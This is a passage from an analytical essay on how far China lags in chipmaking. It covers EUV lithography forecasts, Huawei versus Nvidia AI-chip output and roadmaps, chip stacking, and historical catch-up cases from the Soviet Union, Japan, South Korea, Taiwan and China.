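Langdao's light source is somewhat more powerful than ASML's was in 2010. ASML had 1 watt then and took eight more years to reach 250. Another group, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached around 100 watts with a different method, according to Tom's Hardware. A third team, led by a former ASML scientist, converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs to convert about 5.5%. China may therefore be further along with the light source than with the machine as a whole. Its harder problems are likely to be mirrors, reliability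 and getting thousands of parts to work together.

Korean specialists were sceptical of the October announcement. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, who thought China might be trying to persuade Washington that US restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said state-backed projects were under pressure to show results and could attract funding by publicising prototypes.

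CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* makes a similar point about Xizhi, a lithography machine from Hangzhou. Officials advertised lines 8 nm wide, but the machine draws them point by point with an electron beam, which is far too slow for mass production. SMEE's record is another reason for caution. In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced a 28 nm machine, then deleted the post. Two years later a government contract set off rumours of the same machine, but the contract was for a model that prints 110 nm features.

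Scepticism about announcements can also lead outsiders to underestimate China's progress. Nobody announced the Shenzhen prototype, and Aishengna has no website. China's most serious projects may be the last ones outsiders hear about, so domestic machines in working fabs are a better sign of progress than the number of press releases.

### What the forecasts count

In March 2026 Dylan Patel predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. The AI Futures Project's date for EUV is about a decade later, but both predictions could come true, because ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019.

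Other forecasts have the same problem. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. That is harder to achieve than a working machine, since an industry could supply every Chinese fab and still sell nothing abroad. The survey is more useful on the obstacles, because the experts rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign chipmaking equipment combined. The later role of former ASML engineers suggests they were right.

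Crowd forecasts depend just as much on wording. Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, has a question on when China will manufacture EUV machines domestically. The answer depends on what "fully functional" means, since a single prototype might qualify many years before a Chinese fab sells chips made with EUV. The AI Futures Project finds the forecasts from RAND's forecasting initiative similarly sensitive to wording. It also notes that neither set of forecasts comes with much reasoning, which makes it hard to tell what would change a forecaster's mind.

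Even reports of a single forecast can differ by several years. UBS thought China was unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade, meaning before 2036. The Next Web changed this to "this decade" in its headline, which could mean by 2030.

Estimates of how far behind China is also need to be converted into how long it will need to build its own machines. In September 2026, a Zeiss executive put the gap at about 15 years (*China liegt 15 Jahre in der Chipfertigung zurück*, 2026). Zeiss profits from ASML's lead, but its engineers know the optics better than anyone. UBS compared China's position to where ASML was in 2004.

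The table matches each statement to a year in ASML's history, then adds the time ASML and its customers needed from that year to reach TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020.

| Statement | Matching year for ASML | Years from there to 2020 | Implied date for China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeiss executive: about 15 years behind in 2026 | 2011 | 9 | 2035 |
| Beijing's target: working chips by 2028 | 2008 | 12 | 2040 |
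| Patel: pre-commercial machines by 2030 | 2010 | 10 | 2040 |
| Reuters' sources: working chips by 2030 | 2008 | 12 | 2042 |
| UBS: level with ASML in 2004 | 2004 | 16 | 2042 |

The conversion is rough, especially for the Zeiss figure, which may refer to more than EUV. But it puts statements that seem to range from 2028 to beyond 2036 within seven years of each other, and most fall inside the AI Futures Project's range of 2037 to 2044. If China moves one and a half times as fast as ASML did, the same statements imply dates between 2032 and 2038. Disagreement over how fast China can repeat ASML's work therefore affects the estimated date about as much as disagreement over where China stands now.

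China would still trail TSMC on any of these dates. If SMIC needs EUV to match TSMC's 3 nm process of 2022 and gets its first commercial machines in 2038, its 3 nm chips will arrive at least 15 years after TSMC's. SMIC could do better by pushing multipatterning further or stacking chips, but both raise its costs.

China would also need a lot of machines. ASML shipped its 100th EUV machine ten years after it delivered the pre-production model to Samsung, and it now makes about 70 a year. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese firms could want more than 100 a year if they try to catch up with the United States in AI chips.

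## What a lag of years means in computing power

What China loses by being five years behind depends on how much the leader improves in five years. If the leader grows by a factor of g each year and the follower is L years behind, the leader is ahead by:

ratio = g^L

If transistor density doubles every three years, g is 1.26, and a five-year lag means the leader's chips are about three times as dense as the follower's. The computing power of the AI chips that companies sell grows much faster. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it doubles about every nine months, so g is about 2.5 and a five-year lag means a factor of about 100.

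The table applies the formula to several quantities. The rates for Nvidia's chips come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the slower rate for density is TSMC's from 2020 to 2024.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Ratio for a five-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor density at TSMC's recent pace | 5.7 years | 1.8 |
| Memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre chips | 3.3–3.4 years | 2.8 |
| Transistor density, if it doubled every three years | 3 years | 3.2 |
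| Peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips (16-bit arithmetic) | 1.4 years | 11 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 9 months | 100 |

Chips get faster through denser transistors, larger pieces of silicon and better circuits, and total computing power also grows as factories make more chips. The formula holds only if the leader grew steadily and the follower is now where the leader was L years ago. China's lag depends on the measure. It can be five years behind in manufacturing process, further behind in the computing power it produces because it makes so few chips, and less far behind in the computing power it owns because it buys chips abroad.

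A follower five years behind catches up in ten years if it moves at 1.5 times the leader's pace, according to the closing-time formula, L ÷ (s − 1). That pace is much harder to sustain when the quantity grows quickly. If the leader's density doubles every three years, the follower has to improve 32-fold in those ten years while the leader improves tenfold. If the leader's computing power doubles every nine months, the follower has to quadruple its output every year, a millionfold increase over the ten years, while the leader's output grows ten thousandfold.

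Even the leader can't expand its computing power ten-thousand-fold in ten years. Dylan Patel estimates that American companies were investing nearly $1 trillion in data centres in 2026. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, computing power per dollar grows about 32-fold in ten years, so ten thousand times as much computing power would then cost more than $300 trillion a year, well over twice the world's annual output. Unless chips start improving much faster, growth will slow long before then, and how long the gap in computing power takes to close depends heavily on when growth slows.

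### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications on paper.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts by owner, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% for Google alone. That count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's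 total, and including them would raise the 5% to between 7% and 8%.

China makes much less computing power than it owns. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, worth 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and each is much weaker, so its output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimates. Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production, but Nvidia isn't the only large American producer. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

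Solving the ratio formula for the lag gives L = log(ratio) ÷ log(g). The last three rows of the table use this formula with g = 2.5.

| What the comparison covers | Ratio | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor density, SMIC's N+3 against similar TSMC processes | about 1 | 5–6 years, by launch date |
| Best Huawei chip against Nvidia's best, 2026 | about 7 | 3–4 years, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| AI computing power in China against the United States since 2022 | about 7 | about 2 years |
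| Huawei's output against Nvidia's, 2026 | about 26 | about 3.5 years |
| The same, if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM | about 200 | almost 6 years |

The last two lags could be up to a year too long, because the market grew about sixfold in 2023. The lag in installed computing power is the shortest because Chinese companies bought so many foreign chips, and they still do. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

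Huawei's 2026 output is also higher than what China could make on its own. About 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips use a cheaper, slower kind of memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 rely on HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on HBM smuggled in 2026. Only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

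### What the roadmaps promise

Huawei is now behind in chip design, but in 2019 it designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, according to Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who disputed Huang's "nanoseconds" remark. TSMC made the chip. Huawei then lost access to TSMC and, McGuire said in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, made no more AI chips until 2024.

McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps. Huawei would not make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until the last quarter of 2027, five years after Nvidia did. The chip Nvidia planned for the third quarter of 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei planned for that year.

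Epoch AI's newer comparison gives a smaller gap, of about 17.5 times by 2027. Its figures are for 4-bit arithmetic, in which Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. Both companies' roadmaps have also changed. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September 2026. Nvidia has had delays, and its densest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028.

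The gap widens in both estimates, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Both can be true because the same lag in years produces a larger gap when the leader improves faster. With a four-year lag, a sevenfold gap means that Nvidia's chips improved by about 60% a year over those four years, and a 17.5-fold gap means that they doubled every year.

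Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. That chip would come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. SMIC's next process increases density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from using larger pieces of silicon and putting more of them in each package. Larger pieces have lower yields, and each extra piece makes the package more likely to fail.

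Epoch AI also projected output assuming Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. In that projection, the bottleneck moves from memory to the chips themselves between 2026 and 2028.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
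| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in total computing power halves in two years. If it kept halving every two years after 2028, it would disappear around 2041. In a more optimistic case from Epoch AI, China's memory makers expand their HBM capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's output that year would still be seven times Huawei's if it stopped growing in 2028, and 22 to 33 times Huawei's if it doubled every year instead. In the doubling case, if the gap kept shrinking at the same speed, it would close between 2034 and 2036.

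Those dates depend on China's memory industry continuing to grow as fast as it does now, from a very small base. New plants usually grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so the dates are probably too early unless Nvidia slows down as well. Smuggling wouldn't change them much. Even if Huawei smuggled in more than $40 billion worth of HBM in 2028, ten times as much as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

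### Whether the leading edge is slowing

If the leader stopped completely and the follower kept up the leader's old pace, a five-year lag would take five years to close. If the leader's output instead grew 25% a year while the follower's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gap would close in under seven years.

Transistors are becoming harder to shrink. If a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off, gets much shorter than about a dozen nanometres, too much current leaks through when the transistor is off. Operating voltages have also almost stopped falling, so denser chips run hotter. Cost is another limit. TSMC's step from 2 nm to A14 fits close to 20% more transistors into each square millimetre, so if a wafer costs over 20% more, each transistor becomes more expensive.

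Nvidia has kept improving its chips by other means, but these have limits too. It moved to shorter numbers, 4 bits long where earlier chips used 16, but Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such gains can continue. Nvidia also made its pieces of silicon bigger until they approached the largest size a lithography machine can expose, then began putting two in a package. Packages can still grow, and TSMC plans to go from 5.5 times the maximum exposure size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

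Memory may run short sooner. Nvidia first planned a terabyte of memory for each Rubin Ultra but is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce and expensive. Buyers are also paying more for progress, since the prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips double about every five years.

The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers in quantity. Peak operations don't capture all of the progress. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power, according to Epoch AI.

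If TSMC stalled at the leading edge, SMIC could catch up only if it kept advancing. Without EUV, SMIC reaches its limit at around 5 nm, well before TSMC reaches the physical limits. If TSMC stopped at 1.4 nm and SMIC stayed at 5 nm, TSMC's density advantage would be permanent, but only by a factor of perhaps two or three, and China could make up for it by building more fabs. The case for calling the lead negligible over decades is therefore strongest if the leader stops advancing.

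### Stacking chips

Huawei plans to get past its own limit by building upwards. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit over two layers of silicon and joins their copper pads face to face, a method called hybrid bonding. The joints are so small that a chip of four square centimetres can have over a million connections between the layers, compared with about 12,000 before, according to B.W. Yang of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University. Signals that used to travel a long way across the chip can take a much shorter path between layers.

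TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives Huawei's own results for the phone chip it launched this autumn. The top clock speed rose 13%, from 2.75 to 3.1 gigahertz, after rising only 0.15 gigahertz over the previous three generations. At equal performance the chip needs 41% less power and can run at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would save about a third.

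Huawei also reports a 54% increase in transistor density and promises 1.4 nm chips by 2031. Both figures are misleading because Huawei counts the transistors in all of a chip's layers but divides by the area of only one. SemiAnalysis pointed out that, by the same method, an existing AMD chip with stacked silicon has 460 million transistors per square millimetre, more than Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million.

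Stacking makes chips faster and more efficient, but it doesn't ease SMIC's shortage of wafers. Huawei says the core of its new phone chip covers 62.5% of the area of the previous chip's core. If both layers are that size, the new core uses 25% more silicon.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and heat from the inner layer has to pass through the other one. Yield suffers too. If Huawei bonds whole wafers before testing them, a stack works only when both pieces do:

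yield of a two-layer stack = (yield of one piece)²

At the defect rate assumed in the earlier yield table, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 12% of stacks made from 400-square-millimetre pieces like those in the Ascend 950 would. Bonding failures would lower both figures. Testing each piece first and stacking only the good ones would give almost three times as many working AI chips from the same wafers, but that requires different machines. Yang says those machines are under strict export controls, which is why Huawei bonds whole wafers, but Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. Besi, the leading maker of the machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, which supports Epoch AI's listing.

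Huawei has chosen chip packaging, a field in which China is strong. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign firms for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. But Huawei doesn't plan to stack an AI chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly stack layers made on a 1.6 nm process in 2028, which would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's Ascend 970, also due that year, would have about 137 million.

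The mirror maker Zeiss said in July 2026 that advanced packaging can improve a chip's overall performance but can't fully replace the advantages of EUV (Kuo 2026, *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*). Zeiss has an obvious interest in saying so, but Patel's point applies here too, because the leader can use the same packaging on better chips.

### Whether more chips and cheap power make up the difference

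Kumar argued that China can use more, weaker chips and run them on cheap electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does this by linking 384 Ascend 910C chips so that they work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. It performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second and draws 559 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's GB200 system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales*. Huawei planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026.

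Connecting chips gets harder as a system grows. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do this across 8,192 chips, so data between distant chips travels over shared connections that may be congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei's is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software can improve, and Chinese developers who are short of Nvidia chips have good reason to help. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, nonetheless expected them to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

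Cheap electricity does little to lower the cost of a data centre. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Electricity in some parts of China cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At that price, running the equipment at full power costs about $83 million a year, or 1.3% of what the data centre cost to build. Plentiful power helps China more by letting it build data centres without waiting for a grid connection, but those data centres still need chips. The AI Futures Project treats electricity as secondary for this reason and expects the United States to find enough of it through 2028.

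To match Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents with data centres like Horinger, China would need about 48 gigawatts and $1.8 trillion. It would also have to make about 46 million Ascend 950 chips, because each has about half the computing power of an H100. That is about 30 times as many AI chips as Huawei will make this year.

McGuire did a similar calculation for 2027 and concluded that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to equal Nvidia. If 30% of the chips on each wafer worked, 75% of those survived packaging and half of the wafers went to AI chips, Huawei would need 11 million wafers. TSMC makes about 17 million a year of all kinds. The most generous forecast for SMIC, 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, comes to less than a million a year. McGuire assumed that Huawei could link its chips without losing performance, so the only obstacle in this calculation is the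 number of chips.

Kumar's argument holds better for some tasks than for others. When an AI model answers users, it often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Epoch AI assumes that the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory will cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. It also has half the memory bandwidth, so the two chips would offer the same value for money on these tasks, though the B300 gives about 3.4 times as much raw calculation per dollar. China could therefore run a good deal of everyday AI on its own chips at a tolerable cost, if it had enough HBM to make them.

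## What happened to earlier latecomers in chipmaking

SMIC has recently advanced too slowly to catch up with TSMC, but some earlier latecomers moved much faster. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all started years behind the leading chipmakers and overtook them. The Soviet Union tried for about a quarter of a century and stayed behind. China cut its lag from most of a decade to about two years around the turn of the century, then fell further behind.

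### Britain's ban on textile machines

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a precedent much older than chips. From 1774 Britain banned the export of textile machinery, and it also barred skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, 19 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811 and studied their power looms. In 1814 he opened a factory in Massachusetts that spun and wove cotton under one roof. Parliament repealed the export ban in 1843.

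The ban failed because one person could carry the knowledge and a good workshop could build the machines. People still carry knowledge across borders, as the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen did, but nobody can rebuild an EUV machine from memory.

### Soviet copies

Texas Instruments announced a new family of chips in October 1961. A Soviet institute chose six of them to copy, according to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). Copying remained the main Soviet method. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared Soviet microprocessors with the American originals and found delays of four to seven years. The CIA put the Soviets three to five years behind in memory chips, and thought the gap would be several years longer if output and quality were counted.

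Copying keeps a latecomer behind by at least the time it takes to copy. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) estimated that Soviet engineers needed more than three years to adapt an American chip and start pilot production. If copying takes three years and the leader brings out a new generation every three years, the copier finishes each generation just as the leader launches the next, and the gap never narrows. Copying can even take longer than the original development, as it did when the Soviets copied IBM's System/360 computer.

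The Soviets also made too few chips to learn quickly, because engineers can better see which steps ruin the most chips when they make large volumes. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The shortage of chips also made computers scarce. The Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970 and the United States about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971).

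Buying a foreign factory didn't solve the problem for the Soviet Union. A Japanese company built one in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, an older type that stores data in magnetised wires. The company handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making such memory itself. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity. The CIA reported that the cause was poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

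Western export controls contributed to the Soviet lag, but the CIA put more weight on how the Soviet system worked. Thirty ministries were involved in personal computers. Factory managers earned rewards by meeting quotas, so they avoided changing their products, and customers had to accept whatever they received. In 1985 the CIA expected the Soviets to fall further behind for the rest of the decade.

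### Japan aimed at the next generation

Until the late 1970s, Japan had the same problem as the Soviet Union. Each generation of DRAM held four times as much data as the last, and whenever Japanese companies had nearly mastered one, American companies brought out the next (Shin, 2015, *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*). Japan closed in on the 1K chip as the Americans moved to 4K, and on the 4K chip as they moved to 16K.

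The Japanese then began to develop two generations at once, working on the 64K chip alongside the 16K chip without waiting for an American original. Japan had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the United States. Shin, an economist at the National University of Singapore, calls this a dynamic catch-up strategy.

The change coincided with the VLSI project, a partnership between the Japanese government and the chipmakers that ran from 1976 to 1980. Historians disagree about how much the project achieved. Only 15–20% of its budget went to joint laboratories, and its main cooperative success was in electron-beam equipment. Shin thinks its larger contribution was to point the companies towards the next generation and better manufacturing.

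Japan won the DRAM market through its strength in manufacturing. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers, and the best American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's. By July 1981 Hitachi was the world's largest producer of 64K chips, making 200,000 a quarter while Motorola made 125,000, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Most American makers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

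Developing two generations at once is expensive. Between 1973 and 1978, Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8% of their sales on factories and equipment, compared with 12% for American ones. The Japanese firms belonged to large industrial groups that could support them through a slump, and the government kept credit cheap and tariffs high. American firms made it easier for them to catch up by cutting investment after the 1973 oil shock and hesitating to move to larger wafers. US antitrust rules also kept AT&T and IBM, which had the most money, from selling chips on the open market.

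### South Korea bought the machines

When Samsung was planning its move into memory chips in the early 1980s, a government research institute warned that such an industry was possible only in a country with more than 100 million people, an income of over $10,000 per person and domestic buyers for more than half its chips. South Korea met none of these conditions.

Samsung started with foreign technology, which it licensed between 1983 and 1985 from companies including Micron and Intel in the United States and Sharp in Japan (Ju 2019, in a Korean semiconductor journal). Samsung also recruited Korean engineers who had trained in America. It built its factory in six months when two or three years was normal, and its first 64K chip in 1983 cut the gap with the leaders from ten years to four, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*.

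Korean chipmakers hardly tried to make their own machines. In 1989 they imported 97% of their equipment and 90% of their materials, and exported about 90% of their chips. They put their money into factories. From 1987 to 1992 Samsung's chip division invested 40% of its revenue, about twice the industry average.

Samsung also made two risky choices that succeeded. It moved early to 8-inch wafers, during a recession in which equipment makers were offering large discounts, so it paid about a third less than before for each unit of output. And when memory cells no longer fitted on a flat surface, Samsung stacked them above the silicon, while the market leaders, Toshiba and NEC, dug them into it and had to switch to stacking when their yields fell. In 1991 Samsung was the first company to mass-produce the 16M chip. It led the world in DRAM from 1992 and in all memory from 1993, and South Korea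 overtook Japan in 1999.

Samsung was lucky too. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan effectively set a minimum price for DRAM, which gave Japanese firms an estimated $3–4 billion in extra profits. It also gave Korean firms time to earn back their investments.

Economists disagree about the state's part in this. Keun Lee of Seoul National University argues in *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea* (2024) that the country's catch-up needed government initiatives, including industrial policy. Shin describes memory chips as an exception, where Samsung went ahead although officials predicted failure. The timing supports Shin's account of the decision to enter, since the government launched its joint DRAM research project in October 1986, according to the state research institute ETRI, two years after Samsung began selling its first chips.

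South Korea has kept its lead in memory since it overtook Japan. Between 1993 and 2000, Samsung invested 4.7 times as much in DRAM as the average of its four main Japanese rivals. It put development and production on one site, and engineers from every stage worked together on each new chip. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan records that Samsung pulled further ahead in the slump after 1995. So a latecomer that has taken the lead can be harder to displace than the company it overtook.

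### TSMC took three decades

Taiwan's government set up TSMC in 1987 with the Dutch company Philips as its main industrial partner. TSMC's first process was about two generations, or roughly five years, behind the leaders. It could buy any machine on the market, and as a foundry it didn't compete with its customers. Shin points out that American design firms such as Qualcomm and Broadcom kept their lead by sending production to Taiwan, and their orders paid for TSMC's next factories.

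TSMC took the lead when Intel fell behind schedule. Intel had planned its 10 nm process for around 2016 but couldn't make chips with it in quantity until 2019. TSMC's 7 nm process, which was about as dense, went into volume production in 2018. Other followers dropped out that year, including GlobalFoundries, which gave up on 7 nm because it couldn't justify the cost. Successes such as TSMC's are therefore a biased sample of the companies that tried to catch up.

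### China's first catch-up

China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after the United States, and spent the next quarter-century on Soviet-style planning and self-reliance, according to VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019). From 1990 it tried joint ventures with foreign companies. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, measured the results by the size of the smallest features each country could make on a chip.

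| Year | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 5 microns | 1 micron |
| 1994–95 | 3 microns | 0.35 microns |
| 1997 | 0.8 microns | 0.25 microns |
| 1999 | 0.35 microns | 0.18 microns |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 microns | 0.13 microns |

The auditors concluded that the gap had shrunk from between seven and ten years to two or less. Most of the gain came after 1997. That year China was making chips at 0.8 microns, which put it about nine years behind the United States, on a rough interpolation. By 2001–02 it had reached 0.18 microns and was two or three years behind. Over that period, China made more than two years of American progress each year.

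But much of this was foreign technology located in China. Five of the eight newest large fabs were joint ventures, and foreign capital paid for the other three. One of those three was SMIC, which Taiwanese managers had started in 2000 with money from several countries. The fabs with majority Chinese ownership, such as Hua Hong's venture with Japan's NEC, reached 0.35 microns at best, about seven years after the United States. Washington's practice was to keep China at least two generations behind, but it approved most equipment sales, and its allies didn't share its concern. When the US government stopped an American firm from selling a machine to a Chinese institute in 1998, a German firm sold the institute an equivalent one.

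In 2008 SMIC was making 65 nm chips while American companies were making 45 nm ones, a gap that GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) estimated at one or two years. But only about 7% of the chips made in China were within a generation of the leading edge, and most were four to seven generations old.

The lag then grew, and by the time SMIC reached 14 nm in late 2019 it was about four years behind TSMC, even though it could still import every type of machine except EUV. Imported machines had brought SMIC close to the leading edge, but to stay there it probably had to develop new processes faster than it could. It needed outside help even for 14 nm, and in 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research leader who had helped Samsung reach 14 nm before TSMC had a comparable process.

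### The cases side by side

The last column estimates s, the follower's pace as a multiple of the leader's. Rearranging the closing-time formula gives:

s = 1 + (years of lag closed ÷ years taken)

| Latecomer | Lag at the start | Time taken | Means | Outcome | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, textile machines, 1790 | 19 years | 24 years to Lowell's factory | Emigrants and visitors who remembered designs | Its own machine-made textile industry, despite the ban | – |
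| Soviet Union, chips, from the early 1960s | Unclear; later 4–7 years for each copied microprocessor | Never closed | Copying, a few bought plants | 3–6 years behind in 1984, further in volume | about 1 |
| Japan, memory, 1976 | One generation, 3–4 years | 3 years to draw level | Two generations at once, heavy investment, protected home market | Leader through the 1980s | about 2 |
| South Korea, memory, 1983 | 4 years | 8 years to draw level | Licences, imported machines, exports | Leader since the 1990s | 1.5 |
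| Taiwan, TSMC, 1987 | About 5 years | 31 years | Imported machines, foreign customers | Leader since 2018 | about 1.2 |
| China, 1986 | 7–10 years | 16 years to get within 2 | Joint ventures, foreign-owned fabs, imported machines | About 4 years behind again by 2019 | about 1.4 |

These estimates are rough, and they understate how long the successful latecomers took because they count only from the start of each one's main push. Japan had been trying to catch up since the 1950s, and Samsung had been in the chip business since 1974. SMIC would close a five-year lag in ten years at Samsung's pace and in 25 to 30 years at TSMC's. Earlier latecomers have closed gaps of years in less than a decade or in three decades, and others never have.

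### What made the difference

Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, offer the best-known explanation of why leads change hands. Newcomers overtake when a "window of opportunity" opens and they respond better than the leader does. They describe three kinds of window:

- **Technology.** A new method makes the leader's experience less valuable. Korean electronics firms passed Japanese ones when television went from analogue to digital.
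- **Demand.** A new group of buyers appears, or a slump makes it cheap to enter, as it did when Samsung bought its 8-inch equipment.
- **Institutions and policy.** Governments change the rules, as the 1986 trade agreement did for Korean chipmakers.

Leaders often fail to respond because they are doing well. Japanese firms of the late 1980s thought DRAM was becoming a low-profit commodity and moved their investment elsewhere, while Korean firms had nothing else to move to. Catch-up can also stop halfway. Lee and Malerba call this an aborted catch-up, and China's record between 1997 and 2019 fits that description.

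The theory explains past cases better than it predicts new ones, because a window of opportunity is much easier to recognise after a latecomer has used it. Its proponents accept this. In *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers*, Malerba and Lee (2021) write that catch-up is not deterministic and that nobody can plan it in detail.

Access to foreign machines distinguishes the cases more clearly. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could all buy the best equipment, and the Soviet Union mostly couldn't. Shin quotes the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how Germany and Russia industrialised in the 19th century. Latecomers soon had better blast furnaces than Britain but "were slow to assimilate production of machine tools", because they could buy modern furnaces but lacked the skills to make precision machines. Korean chipmakers followed the same path and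 took the lead while importing nearly all their equipment.

The successful countries also had several competing companies, and their customers could refuse a bad chip. Japan had Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu, and South Korea had Samsung, Hyundai and LG. The successful newcomers also advanced when a leader faltered, but leaders faltered in very different ways and at times no latecomer could have chosen.

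### What China has and lacks

China has money and demand. By VerWey's figures, it bought more chips than the rest of the world combined every year from 2012 to 2016, although it put many of them into goods for export. It therefore doesn't need foreign customers as badly as South Korea did. Japan built its industry on its home market and exported only 19% of its output in 1977. China also has experienced people, including many who learned the trade in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The Hoover Institution's *China’s Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) describes how China hired experts from abroad and acquired foreign technology both legally and illegally.

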